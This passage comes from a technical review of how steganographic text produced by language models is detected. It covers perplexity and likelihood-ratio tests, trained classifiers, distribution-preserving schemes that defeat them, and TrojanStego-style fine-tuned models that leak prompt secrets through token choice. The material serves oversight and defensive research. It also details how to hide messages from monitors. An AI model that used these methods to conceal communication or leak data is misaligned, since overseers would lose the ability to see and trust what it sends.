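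In the toy model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the surprisals of A, B and C are 0.511, 1.204 and 2.303 nats. Ordinary sampling has an average surprisal of 0.898, which is a perplexity of 2.45. The Huffman code emits A half of the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, so its average surprisal is 1.132 and its perplexity is 3.10. The surprisal of a single clean token has a standard deviation of 0.56, so the average over 50 tokens has a standard error of $0.56/\sqrt{50}\approx0.079$, and the gap between the two averages is about three standard errors. A threshold at a perplexity of 2.8 catches roughly 84 per cent of the stego texts and wrongly flags about 5 per cent of the clean ones. With ten tokens, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and the test makes many more mistakes.

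*Linguistic steganography detection based on perplexity* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2008) applied a test of this kind to NICETEXT, an early program that turned secret data into sentences by filling templates from word lists. The test separated NICETEXT output from normal text with over 99 per cent accuracy on samples longer than 400 bytes and over 85 per cent on single sentences. *Linguistic steganography detection algorithm using statistical language model* (Meng, Hang and colleagues, 2009) added two other generators and reported 93.9 per cent accuracy on 2K segments and 96.3 per cent on 5K segments. These old programs produced such poor text that it would probably have stood out even without a payload, so the accuracies are weak evidence of how well perplexity detects a payload in fluent text.

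### Why low perplexity is suspicious too

Designers responded by trying to lower the perplexity of their output. *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* (2018) reports that perplexity rose as the scheme hid more bits per word, and treats low perplexity as evidence of security. Yan and colleagues still list perplexity among the text-quality measures researchers use to assess security.

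A text can also be too predictable. The three-bit coder from the earlier rounding example, which never emits C, produces text with a perplexity of 2.16 if it uses fresh bits at every step, well below the 2.45 of ordinary sampling. A warden who looks only for high values will let this text pass. The absence of C is still suspicious, because an ordinary 50-token text contains no C only about 0.5 per cent of the time ($0.9^{50}\approx0.005$). Real senders who restrict themselves to the most likely words for fluency make a similar mistake. *ADLM -- stega* (2024) warns that this concentrates the word distribution and makes common words recur too often.

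*Auto-Stega* (2025) notes that social-media posts vary greatly in style and stray far from any single language model, so it treats stego text as safest when its perplexity is close to that of human posts. Researchers call the tension between fluency and statistical resemblance the Psic effect. According to *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024), as schemes hide more bits per word, perplexity rises while the statistical distance from the reference text falls, so the less readable text may be harder for a machine to detect. Yan and Murawaki likewise caution that lower perplexity does not make a text harder to detect. A sensible perplexity test therefore flags texts that fall below a lower threshold or above an upper one.

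### Likelihood-ratio tests

Two thresholds are still not enough if the scheme's shifts in token frequencies cancel out in their effect on perplexity. Suppose a scheme emits A, B and C with probabilities of 0.68, 0.17 and 0.15. It uses both the most likely and the least likely token too often, but its perplexity is 2.45, the same as for clean text. A perplexity test can barely distinguish the two, however long the text is.

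The likelihood ratio from the previous section does much better here. A warden who suspects this particular scheme adds $\ln(0.68/0.6)=0.125$ for every A, $\ln(0.17/0.3)=-0.568$ for every B and $\ln(0.15/0.1)=0.405$ for every C. Stego text averages 0.049 nats per token, so the likelihood ratio is typically about 12 to 1 after 50 tokens and about 19,000 to 1 after 200. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025) applies to token distributions, no other test with the same false-positive rate catches more stego texts than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Even against the Huffman code, the ratio catches 91 per cent of the stego texts and perplexity 84 per cent, at nearly the same false-positive rate.

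To compute the likelihood ratio, the warden needs a hypothesis about the scheme, because the numerator is the probability of the text under that scheme. A wrong hypothesis can mislead him. If he applies the weights for the Huffman code to text from the 0.68/0.17/0.15 scheme, the log of the ratio averages −0.018 nats per token, which is slight evidence that the text is clean. Perplexity doesn't require a hypothesis about the scheme, which is why people use it even though it misses some schemes.

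A known flaw in a scheme sometimes gives the warden a specific hypothesis to test. Arithmetic coding with limited precision can never produce some very improbable tokens, just as the three-bit coder can never produce C. *STEALTH* (2026), which introduces a scheme without this flaw, describes a test by Cao and colleagues that checks whether these tokens are missing. The amount of text needed depends on the precision. For 32-bit arithmetic coding on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the tokens it cannot produce have a combined probability of $1.7\times10^{-6}$ per step. An ordinary sampler would emit one of them about once in 590,000 tokens, so a warden would need well over a million tokens before their absence became strong evidence.

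### When the prompt, temperature or model is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the warden scores the text with the distributions the sender used, but a real warden often lacks the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are unsurprising given that request, but a detector that has only the answer gives it a high perplexity because the two words appear together. The error can also go the other way, since "4, 5, 6" has a very low perplexity after almost any opening that involves counting. Without the prompt, much of the variation in perplexity between texts comes from what someone asked for, and this can easily hide a small excess due to a payload.

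The temperature matters as much. If users sample from the toy model at a temperature of 0.7, the probabilities become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Clean text then has a perplexity of 2.19 when the warden scores it with the probabilities for temperature 1. Suppose he collects such texts, each 50 tokens long, and sets a threshold that flags 5 per cent of them. Texts of the same length from another user, who samples at temperature 1 and hides nothing, will exceed that threshold about half of the time.

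A different scoring model changes the size of the gap between clean and stego text. If clean tokens have probabilities $P(x)$, stego tokens have probabilities $Q(x)$ and the warden scores both with a model $M$, the difference in average surprisal is

$$\sum_x \bigl(Q(x)-P(x)\bigr)\bigl(-\ln M(x)\bigr)$$

An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so the logarithm is constant and the sum is zero. In the toy example, every text would have a perplexity of exactly 3. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (2021) reports, using two small neural networks, that clean and stego texts had indistinguishable perplexities under a randomly initialised network but different ones under a trained network. The scoring model does not have to be perfect. If it estimates the probabilities of the toy tokens as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gap between ordinary sampling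 and the Huffman code is still about 2.5 standard errors after 50 tokens.

A perplexity threshold carries over badly from one language model to another. *You've Changed* (2025) scored texts from several models with GPT-2 and compared the resulting perplexity distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. The test could tell the models apart, while two halves of one model's output matched. A warden who calibrates on one chatbot's replies may therefore flag another chatbot for its ordinary style. Changing the proportions in a mixture of two models' texts did not always shift the mean perplexity significantly, so a test of the mean can miss a change. Fine-tuning also changes perplexity, and Westphal and colleagues derive a lower bound for models that encode through buckets.

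### Detectors of machine-written text

Several well-known tools use similar scores to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. DetectGPT and its faster successor, Fast-DetectGPT, look for what *SPADE* (2026) describes as local maxima of probability curvature. Roughly, a machine's text tends to have a higher probability than slight variations on it, and this is less true of human text.

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, deals with the capybara problem by dividing one score by another:

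$$B(s)=\frac{\ln\text{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\ln\text{X-PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

The denominator is the log of the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's next-token predictions are under a second, closely related model, averaged over the text. An odd topic raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio stays fairly stable. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written. Binoculars detected over 90 per cent of ChatGPT texts while wrongly flagging 0.01 per cent of human ones.

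This performance doesn't transfer to hidden messages, because chatbot replies are machine-written with or without a payload, and Binoculars should flag either kind. Binoculars treats a high ratio as a sign of human authorship, and the awkward word choices that reveal a crude scheme's payload can raise the ratio. If both scoring models are the toy model itself, the denominator is its entropy, 0.898 nats. Ordinary samples then have an average ratio of 1, and the Huffman code's average is $1.132/0.898\approx1.26$.

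Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, instead treated a high Binoculars score as a sign of a payload. He prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite sentences so that each hinted at one of eight colours and thus carried three bits. The model does the encoding by following the prompt, and the sampler is ordinary. The 300 encoded texts had a mean score of 1.649 (standard deviation 1.230), compared with 1.338 (standard deviation 0.728) after a model paraphrased them. The difference is statistically significant, but an individual score would be weak evidence because scores vary widely and more than a third of the texts did not score lower after paraphrasing.

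The comparison is also hard to interpret because the paraphrases still carried some of the hidden message. A decoder recovered the right colour for 54.8 per cent of the paraphrased sentences, against 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. The score may also have responded to the paraphrasing rather than to the payload. Measuring the payload's effect would require comparing the encoded texts with rewrites by the same model under a similar instruction but without a payload.

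Shportko also offers a theorem to explain why encoding should raise the score. Under this theorem, adding a payload to a text while preserving the meaning must increase the text's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, by about the complexity of the payload. In the proof, Shportko assumes that each text can be reconstructed from a short description of the meaning, then infers that the description can be reconstructed from each text, which doesn't follow. Even if the theorem held, it would not give the warden a test, because text from an ordinary sampler already contains the complexity of the sampler's random choices, and in an exact scheme the payload replaces those choices.

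### Hiding one text in another

*LLMs Can Hide Text in Other Text of the Same Length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2026) presents Calgacus, a scheme that hides a message in an unrelated text with the same number of tokens. The sender runs the message through a language model and records the rank of each token, where rank 1 is the model's most probable token. The sender then gives the model a secret prompt, such as the opening of a recipe, and at each step picks the token with the recorded rank. A receiver with the same model and prompt recovers the ranks from the recipe and uses them to regenerate the message. The scheme changes only how tokens are picked and leaves the model unmodified.

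One of Norelli and Bronstein's examples hides a denunciation of Julius Caesar in instructions for roast boar. The result reads like a recipe, apart from slips such as "garlic herb crêotes". Such slips are expected because the ranks come from the secret and do not depend on how certain the model is about the recipe. Norelli and Bronstein illustrate this with a sentence about the Roman invasions of Britain that breaks off after "Gaius Julius". Their model, Llama 3 8B, gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95 per cent, so an ordinary sampler would nearly always choose it. Calgacus chooses it only if the next recorded rank is 1. In an *Economist* article they analysed, only about 40 per cent of the tokens had that rank.

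These figures suggest a strong likelihood-ratio test. If the top token has a probability of 0.95 and the scheme picks it 40 per cent of the time, that step yields an average of

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.95}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.05}\approx1.14\ \text{nats}$$

so four such steps put the typical odds near 100 to 1. The warden would need a good estimate of the model's probabilities, but at a nearly certain step the neighbouring words often determine the next one even without the secret prompt.

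Norelli and Bronstein measured the total log-probability of each text, which is a less sensitive test. They scored 1,000 Reddit posts and comments, all cut to 85 tokens and all more recent than Llama 3's training data. They chose three of these, one of average probability, one two standard deviations above average and one two below, and hid each in 100 different texts by varying the prompt. The stego texts all fell within the range of the real posts, so no threshold on total probability could catch all of them without also flagging some real posts. That range is very wide, however, because the posts covered many topics and styles. A warden who knew how one particular person writes might be better at separating stego texts from that person's real posts.

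On average, the original message had a higher likelihood than the stego texts that concealed it, so anyone holding both could usually pick out the original. This also worked when Norelli and Bronstein scored the texts with Phi-3, a smaller model that wasn't used to generate them. But a warden who intercepts a recipe can't make this comparison without the original.

Someone looking for the hidden message might obtain candidates by guessing prompts and decoding the text with each one. The overlap in probabilities then helps the sender, because some prompts produce text about as probable as the original. In one example, an invented order to attack Cappadocia has a log-probability of −107, and the cooking text that hides it has −132. Decoding the cooking text with a false prompt produces an order to attack Poland, with a log-probability of −115. Since this is higher than the cooking text's log-probability,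 a sender under pressure could hand over the false prompt, and the decoy's likelihood would make it look like a genuine message.

Unlike bit-based schemes, Calgacus works only if the secret is text the model can predict. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a string of random hexadecimal digits, the ranks were so high that the recipe turned into gibberish. A sender therefore can't protect the secret by encrypting it first. Even with readable secrets, quality depends on the combination of secret and prompt. Stinebrickner, Mantzaris and Ghantous (2026), in *Semantic Length Limits in LLM Based Steganography*, ran 2,600 trials with ten combinations and found that the text broke down after 20 to 450 tokens. The combinations with low average ranks lasted longest. Ghantous and Mantzaris (2026), in *CARTS*, formally analyze the scheme's keys but set aside whether its output can pass for ordinary text,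 so the evidence on detection still comes mainly from the Reddit comparison.

### Distribution-preserving schemes

All of these tests perform at chance against a distribution-preserving scheme, provided the warden's clean texts come from the sender's model and settings. In that case, perplexity, likelihood ratios and Binoculars scores have the same expected value and spread for stego texts as for clean ones. In the toy model, the exact scheme has an expected surprisal of 0.898 nats and a perplexity of 2.45, the same as ordinary sampling.

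Yan and Murawaki used GPT-2, OPT-1.3b and Llama-2-7b to hide random 128-bit messages in 1,000 texts per condition. Texts generated with their range coder and with SparSamp had median perplexities close to those of ordinary sampling.

*STEALTH* bounds a warden's advantage against an implementation that runs on real hardware. Its sampler assigns every candidate token a random waiting time, divides it by the token's probability and emits the token with the smallest result. If the waiting times were truly random, each token would be emitted with exactly the probability the model gives it. The scheme derives them from the key and payload, but they look random to an outsider. Rounding errors would add less than 0.002 to the warden's advantage over a million messages of 300 tokens each. The number of messages can reveal more than their wording does. In the experiments, 37 of 600 payloads needed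 a second comment before the receiver could decode them, and a sender who posts extra comments only when necessary may reveal a little through how many he posts.

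## Trained classifiers for text with hidden messages

A warden who can't write down the probabilities of clean and stego text can try to train a neural network to tell them apart, using labeled examples of texts with and without payloads. He needs plenty of the scheme's output but doesn't need to know how the scheme works. These classifiers usually target schemes in which the sampler encodes the message, and the classifier is given only the text, not the prompt, the model or the key.

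### The standard experiment

In its cleanest form, the experiment uses a single language model. The researcher generates several thousand ordinary samples and, with the same prompts and settings, an equal number of texts with random payloads. Most of them go into a training set. A smaller validation set shows when to stop training, and a test set that the network has never seen gives the accuracy. For each text $x_i$, the network outputs a number $f(x_i)$ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

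$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\ln f(x_i)+(1-y_i)\ln(1-f(x_i))\bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a stego text and 0 for a clean one. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when

$$f(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of the text among the clean and the stego examples. The odds $f/(1-f)$ then equal $Q/P$, so an ideal classifier ends up computing the likelihood ratio without anyone having told it the formula. If the two distributions are identical, it outputs one half for every text.

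$P$ is the distribution the clean examples came from, which usually isn't the model's. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers generally use human-written sentences from a public dataset as their clean texts. They then give the opening words of those sentences to a model, which hides a payload in its continuation. Of the 60 neural detectors in the survey, 46 used tweets, 43 used film reviews from IMDB and 31 used news articles. The shared openings keep the topics similar, but the two classes still differ in whether a person or a model wrote them.

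### From recurrent networks to large language models

The detectors of 2019 and 2020 were small networks that learned about language only from their own training data. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary, so it can detect a word that doesn't fit what came before. A convolutional network slides a window along the text and detects odd short phrases. Later designs turned the text into a graph, with words as nodes and their associations as links, to detect irregularities across a whole passage.

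From 2021, researchers increasingly built on BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. They added a small classifier that takes BERT's internal representation of the text as input, and trained it on labelled examples. This makes better use of a limited dataset because BERT already has a good model of ordinary language.

Yan and colleagues list only five detectors that can use large language models, all from 2024 or later. One gives ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asks it to classify a new sentence. Another, by Yifan Tang and colleagues (2025), targets well-concealed text from newer schemes and has two modes. In generation mode, the model writes its answer in words. In classification mode, an added output layer turns the model's internal features into a probability in a single pass, which makes training faster. Zhuang Wang and colleagues (2025) combined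 a language model with a database of common-sense facts to catch logical inconsistencies in social-media posts.

Hiding schemes have developed faster than detectors, because most recent schemes work with any language model and need no retraining. Their designers still test them mainly against five detectors published in 2019 and 2020. A claim that a new scheme resists steganalysis may therefore mean only that it evaded networks much weaker than those now available. The best detector is also hard to identify, because researchers use different datasets, generators and schemes, and Yan and colleagues didn't rerun the detectors on a common benchmark.

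### Fine-tuning Llama as a detector

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed results for a large-model detector in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*. They trained copies of GPT-2 on film reviews, news and tweets, then used these models to hide messages with Huffman coding, arithmetic coding and ADG. For each combination of dataset and scheme, they took 10,000 human sentences and 10,000 stego sentences and used three fifths of them to train the detector.

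Bai and colleagues used two open models of similar size as detectors: Llama-7B, an early model from Meta, and Bloomz-7B1. Each training example consisted of a sentence, the question of whether it was steganographic, and the answer. To save computing power, they used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. Llama needed about 4.2 million of these, or 0.06 per cent of the total. The training could run on a single consumer graphics card.

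The table compares the accuracy of the fine-tuned Llama with that of the best of seven older detectors, in per cent:

| Dataset | Hiding scheme | Best older detector | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Huffman coding | 82 | 91 |
| Film reviews | Arithmetic coding | 74 | 89 |
| Film reviews | ADG | 73 | 89 |
| News | Huffman coding | 79 | 90 |
| News | Arithmetic coding | 71 | 88 |
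| News | ADG | 72 | 88 |
| Tweets | Huffman coding | 72 | 82 |
| Tweets | Arithmetic coding | 68 | 79 |
| Tweets | ADG | 67 | 78 |

Llama performed well only after fine-tuning. Without it, Llama scored between 49 and 54 per cent and classified nearly every tweet as steganographic. ChatGPT, given 32 examples, scored between 49 and 70 per cent. Among the older detectors, extra complexity improved results little. On arithmetic-coded film reviews, a single-layer network beat five of the six others.

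Accuracy also rose with length, from below 80 per cent for sentences of fewer than 10 tokens to at least 90 per cent above 20 tokens and 100 per cent above 70. Short texts don't contain much evidence. The detector wrongly flagged the human tweet "Yay" and missed the hidden message in "Bit worried my poor pup". Most of the sentences it misclassified were short and fluent, and it usually made more false alarms than misses.

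### Machine prose or hidden message?

Since people wrote the clean sentences, the accuracies in the table mix two differences. Let $H$ be the distribution of human text, $M$ that of ordinary samples from the model and $Q$ that of stego text. The log-likelihood ratio that an ideal classifier learns splits into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{Q(x)}{H(x)}=\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}+\ln\frac{M(x)}{H(x)}$$

Only the term with $Q/M$ depends on the payload. The term with $M/H$ separates machine prose from human prose, whether or not the text contains a hidden message.

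The toy model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 shows how this can mislead. Suppose that people use A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that a researcher trains a classifier to distinguish human text from the output of an exact scheme. The ideal classifier adds $\ln(0.6/0.5)=0.182$ for every A, nothing for a B and $\ln(0.1/0.2)=-0.693$ for every C. Stego text averages 0.040 nats per token in favour of a payload, so the classifier will do well on a test set of fairly long texts. Ordinary samples from the model have the same average, so the classifier flags them just as often. Text from the cruder Huffman code, which emits C a quarter of the time, averages −0.082, so the classifier would label it as human writing.

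The fine-tuned Llama's accuracy suggests that it was mostly detecting machine prose. At the divergence that Yan and Murawaki measured for ADG on GPT-2, Pinsker's inequality limits any detector to about 52 per cent accuracy on a text of 28 tokens, the average length of the ADG film reviews. Llama scored 89 per cent on those reviews. For the payload alone to account for that score, the divergence would have to be at least 400 times as large. Bai and colleagues used their own copies of GPT-2, and implementations vary, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 400.

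Their results for Discop are even harder to attribute to the payload. They trained a general version of Llama on a mixture of datasets. On film reviews, it flagged 53 of 1,000 human texts and 761 of 999 Discop texts, an accuracy of 85.4 per cent. But Discop, correctly implemented, leaves the model's distribution unchanged, so the detector would flag ordinary samples at the same settings just as often, about 76 per cent of the time. If the clean texts had been ordinary samples instead of human reviews, the accuracy would have been 50 per cent.

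The ranking of the schemes is also odd. The general detector scored 94 per cent on arithmetic coding, 92 per cent on ADG and 89 per cent on Huffman coding. Huffman coding distorts the probabilities most, so a detector that responded to the payload should find it by far the easiest of the three.

Bai and colleagues attribute their detector's success to the ability of large models to judge whether a text is fluent and makes sense. That is plausible, but GPT-2 often writes nonsense even when its text contains no hidden message. A much stronger detector can easily spot such mistakes, and newer generators make fewer of them.

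Detecting machine prose can help a censor who expects people to write their own posts, but not an overseer of AI agents, whose text is all machine-written. Before relying on a high score, the overseer should check that the clean texts and those with hidden messages came from the same model, with the same prompts, temperature and restrictions on rare tokens, and that they had the same length and ended in the same way. The classifier could learn a mismatch in any of these instead of signs of a hidden message. In the news data of Bai and colleagues, for example, human sentences averaged 23 tokens and arithmetic-coded ones 26. A simple control is to run the trained detector on ordinary samples from the generator and count how many it flags.

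### New domains, schemes and payload rates

A classifier learns a boundary between two particular collections of text. If either collection changes, the boundary may no longer separate them. Fragments and slang are suspicious in a film review but normal in a tweet, so a detector trained on reviews will misjudge tweets even if the hiding scheme stays the same.

Bai and colleagues tested this by training on one dataset or scheme and testing on another. Llama's performance barely fell when they switched between arithmetic coding and ADG, but it fell considerably more when they switched datasets, and transfer was weakest with tweets. These results also fit the idea that Llama had learned to detect machine-written prose. Arithmetic coding and ADG both stay close to ordinary GPT-2 output, so a detector of GPT-2 prose should work equally well on both. But changing the dataset changes both the human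 sentences and the version of GPT-2 that imitates them.

Their general detector raised more false alarms after such a shift, wrongly flagging 5.3 per cent of human film reviews but 12.4 per cent of human news sentences. On arithmetic-coded news it scored 81 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the Llama trained on that task. The best of the older detectors scored 71 per cent, even after training on the news data.

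A classifier trained on one hiding scheme can be confidently wrong about another. In the toy model, the Huffman code uses C too often, while the three-bit coder never uses it. A classifier trained on Huffman text learns to treat an absence of Cs as evidence that a text has no hidden message, so it will be especially confident that the three-bit coder's output is clean. A new language model raises the same problem, since both its ordinary output and the distortions that a scheme adds may differ from those in the training data.

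Lowering the payload rate reduces a detector's evidence by more than it reduces the payload. Suppose the Huffman sender hides bits at only a quarter of the steps, chosen at random, and samples normally at the others. The payload falls to a quarter, but the probability of C falls from 0.25 to 0.1375, and the average evidence falls from 0.092 to 0.007 nats per token, about a thirteenth of its earlier value. The test that flags 50-token texts with nine or more Cs now catches only about 24 per cent of stego texts instead of 91 per cent, with the same false-positive rate.

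Researchers have proposed many ways to make detectors work in new domains. Yan and colleagues list methods that learn features common to the old and new domains, and few-shot methods that need only a handful of labelled examples from the new one. Other methods use unlabelled texts from the new domain. In pseudo-labelling, the old detector labels these texts, and the researcher retrains it on those labels as if they were correct. Test-time entropy minimisation adjusts the detector to make its predictions on the new texts less uncertain.

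These methods can recover accuracy when the payload leaves a similar mark in both domains and only the surrounding style has changed. They can't help if the scheme leaves no mark. Pseudo-labelling may also make a detector more confident without making it better at finding payloads. This can happen if the detector's original predictions mostly reflected who wrote the text, because retraining on them will reinforce that bias. The survey gives no accuracies for these methods, so it doesn't show how much they recover in practice.

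### Range coding against BERT, RoBERTa and human judges

The range coding paper by Yan and Murawaki has much better clean texts. They generated 5,000 pairs of texts with each of three models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3b and Llama-2-7b. Each pair consisted of an ordinary sample and a text with a payload, both with the same number of tokens. The prompts were the first ten words of web pages, the temperature was 1, and the sampler could choose from the entire vocabulary. The payload was close to the maximum, at about 5.9 bits per token with GPT-2, 4.7 with OPT-1.3b and 3.6 with Llama-2-7b, so the test was close to the easiest possible for a detector that responded only to payload size.

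They then fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa, a BERT-like model with improved training, to tell the two kinds of text apart. They also asked three people to judge a mixture of 250 stego and 250 clean texts. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Detector | GPT-2 | OPT-1.3b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 49.3 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 51.1 | 50.1 | 51.3 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 48.9 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
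| Human judges | 47.8 | 46.6 | 50.6 |

The same classifiers scored between 47.6 and 51.8 per cent on SparSamp, another exact scheme. With a test set of 1,000 to 2,000 texts, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 per cent is between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so chance could explain the 52.6 per cent score among so many results.

The human judges had to say whether each text was machine-generated and contained hidden information. On OPT-1.3b output they flagged 41 per cent of the stego texts and, as the reported precision implies, about 48 per cent of the clean ones. With 500 texts, a gap of this size could easily be chance. Human judgement is also a weak test because, as Yan and Murawaki point out, statistical classifiers already outperform people at this task by combining cues too faint for a reader to notice.

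### What a chance-level score shows

An accuracy of 50 per cent shows that one detector, with a given amount of training, failed on one set of texts. There may have been nothing to find, or the detector may have been too weak to find it, and we can't tell which from the range coding experiment by itself. Yan and Murawaki used batches of 2,048 texts and went through the training data 20 times, so they updated the network's weights only about 40 to 60 times. The Llama of Bai and colleagues, with batches of four, received 3,000 updates in a single pass. Larger batches give steadier updates, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but 40 to 60 is few enough that the classifiers may not have finished learning.

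BERT's failure to detect range-coded text would have been more informative with a positive control, if the same BERT, trained the same way, had detected Huffman-coded text from the same models. The published comparison covers only range coding and SparSamp, on which even a good classifier should score at chance, as a useless one would.

The argument therefore rests on the proof, which also applies to detectors that nobody has built yet, provided its assumptions hold. A series of failed classifiers cannot rule out that the next one will succeed.

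Detection accuracy for ADG on short texts cannot exceed about 52 per cent, which is so close to chance that a test on 1,000 texts could easily miss the difference and make ADG look as secure as range coding. But a warden who has an exact copy of the model and knows the grouping could typically reach odds of 100 to 1 that a sender is using ADG after about 41,000 tokens, or some 1,500 short messages. The same warden would gain no evidence against a sender using range coding.

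## Comparing outputs with a reference copy of the model

An overseer with a trusted copy of the model can calculate what clean text looks like, whereas a trained classifier has to learn this from examples. If the model is suspect because a stranger fine-tuned it, the overseer can compare its output with that of the original. If the weights are sound but the sampler may not be, the overseer can repeat the generation with the same random numbers and check that every token matches.

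### A model that leaks its prompt

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model to hide part of its prompt in its replies, then publishes it as, say, a good summariser. The victim might be, to take an example from Westphal and colleagues, a bank or hospital that runs the model on its own servers, cut off from the internet, because it doesn't trust outside providers with its data. The attacker never sees the prompts, but he can read the model's output in reports the victim publishes, or send a harmless email and wait for the reply the model drafts. The encoding is in the weights, and the victim uses an ordinary sampler.

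The code sorts tokens into two buckets by their ID numbers in the vocabulary, where even IDs stand for 0 and odd IDs for 1. The secret is a key of four lowercase letters, which ASCII encodes as 32 bits, so 32 tokens carry it. To teach the code to Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, Meier and colleagues generated about 405,000 replies per model with a sampler that allowed only tokens whose IDs had the right parity. They then fine-tuned each model on its replies until it could use the code without the restriction.

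The fully fine-tuned Llama encoded all 32 bits correctly in 87.4 per cent of replies when the key was new but the prompt was familiar, and in 56.1 per cent when both were new. Ministral did so in 78 per cent of replies to familiar prompts, and a majority vote over three replies raised this to 97 per cent. A user could disable this leak without detecting it by training the model further on harmless examples. After about 1,500 examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96 to 65 per cent, and after 7,000 it was at the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

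### How far the output moves

The abstract of *TrojanStego* claims that the compromised models can evade human detection, but the paper's experiment hardly supports this. Three annotators, deciding by majority, picked the compromised model's reply out of a pair 91 per cent of the time for Llama and 86 per cent for Ministral. When they judged single replies, they were right about 80 per cent of the time. They noticed odd spellings and capital letters, which appear when the natural token has the wrong parity. However, unlike an ordinary user, the annotators knew that some replies were compromised.

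The change also lowered some benchmark scores. The fully fine-tuned Llama lost 11.3 per cent on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and nothing on two others. The largest losses were on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact formatting instructions. Llama lost 19.4 per cent and Ministral lost 55.3 per cent. A model that can use only half of its vocabulary at each step often cannot produce the exact string a task requires.

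Westphal and colleagues trained similar models with the parity code and with a harder one based on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. They also tried mixing in ordinary instruction data as a quarter of the training examples. The table gives the average change on four benchmarks, in percentage points, with ASCII as the letter code throughout:

| Model and training | Parity buckets, hidden messages only | Parity buckets, mixed data | Embedding buckets, hidden messages only | Embedding buckets, mixed data |
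|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | −18.1 | −5.4 | −9.1 | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | −19.5 | −7.0 | −14.7 | −6.6 |
| Ministral-8B, LoRA | −19.3 | −4.9 | −9.9 | −3.5 |
| Ministral-8B, full | −31.8 | −24.9 | −31.3 | −20.3 |

Using mixed data reversed most of the damage in three of the four rows, and the leak still worked about as well as before or better. An attacker who uses mixed data can offer a model that scores only a few points below the original.

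Westphal and colleagues also measured text quality. Coherence, the similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences, stayed close to the base model's except in the fully fine-tuned Ministral, whose text was noticeably worse. Perplexity and KL divergence rose more, but they judged both to be within the normal range for heavy fine-tuning. The evidence for that judgement is weak. They cite a paper on a common fine-tuning method for the normal range, but a clean model fine-tuned on the same prompts would have been a better comparison. They also computed the divergence from only 20 prompts of 32 tokens each.

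### Why an honest fine-tune looks different too

People fine-tune a model to change its next-token distribution, so the user should expect it to differ from the base. Suppose that honest training on company reports moves the toy model's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The divergence from the base is then about 0.027 nats per token, and after 200 tokens the typical odds that someone has altered the model exceed 200 to 1. A perplexity threshold or a likelihood ratio against the base tests only whether the model has changed. The user already knows that it has, and needs to know what it has learned to do.

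### Two lower bounds and what they allow

The models in these experiments hid one bit per token. Westphal and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model could hide far more and still stay in the normal range, and they support this with two lower bounds. A lower bound is a value below which no scheme of the kind in question can go. A small lower bound leaves open the possibility of a stealthy scheme without showing that anyone has achieved one.

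The first bound concerns KL divergence, with the fine-tuned model's distribution $Q$ first and the base model's $P$ second. The vocabulary has $n$ buckets, and the payload picks one at random. Let $t^*$ be the token in that bucket that the base model considers most likely. The fine-tuned model has to make $t^*$ its own top choice, so that a greedy sampler, which always takes the most likely token, will emit it. The smallest change that does this pools $t^*$ with the $k$ tokens furthest ahead of it, gives all of them their geometric mean $r$, leaves the rest alone and rescales everything to add up to 1. The divergence comes to $\ln(1/Z)$, where

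$$Z=(k+1)\,r+\sum_{t\ \text{not pooled}}p_t$$

Averaged over the buckets, it is at least $\frac{n-1}{n}$ times the expected value of $\ln(1/Z)$, because the base model's top token is already in the right bucket one time in $n$.

Their example has 1,024 buckets, enough to encode 10 bits per token. The two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the second is the required token. Then $r=\sqrt{0.5\times0.3}\approx0.387$, $Z\approx0.775+0.2=0.975$, and the divergence is about 0.026 nats, less than in the example of honest training above.

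The arithmetic is right, but the assumption about the required token does nearly all the work. With 1,024 equally likely buckets, the payload calls for the one containing the second most likely token about once in 1,024 steps. Suppose instead that the required token has a probability of 0.001 and that all tokens other than the top two are small. All three now have to be pooled:

$$r=(0.5\times0.3\times0.001)^{1/3}\approx0.053,\qquad Z\approx0.159+0.199=0.358,\qquad \ln\frac1Z\approx1.03\ \text{nats}$$

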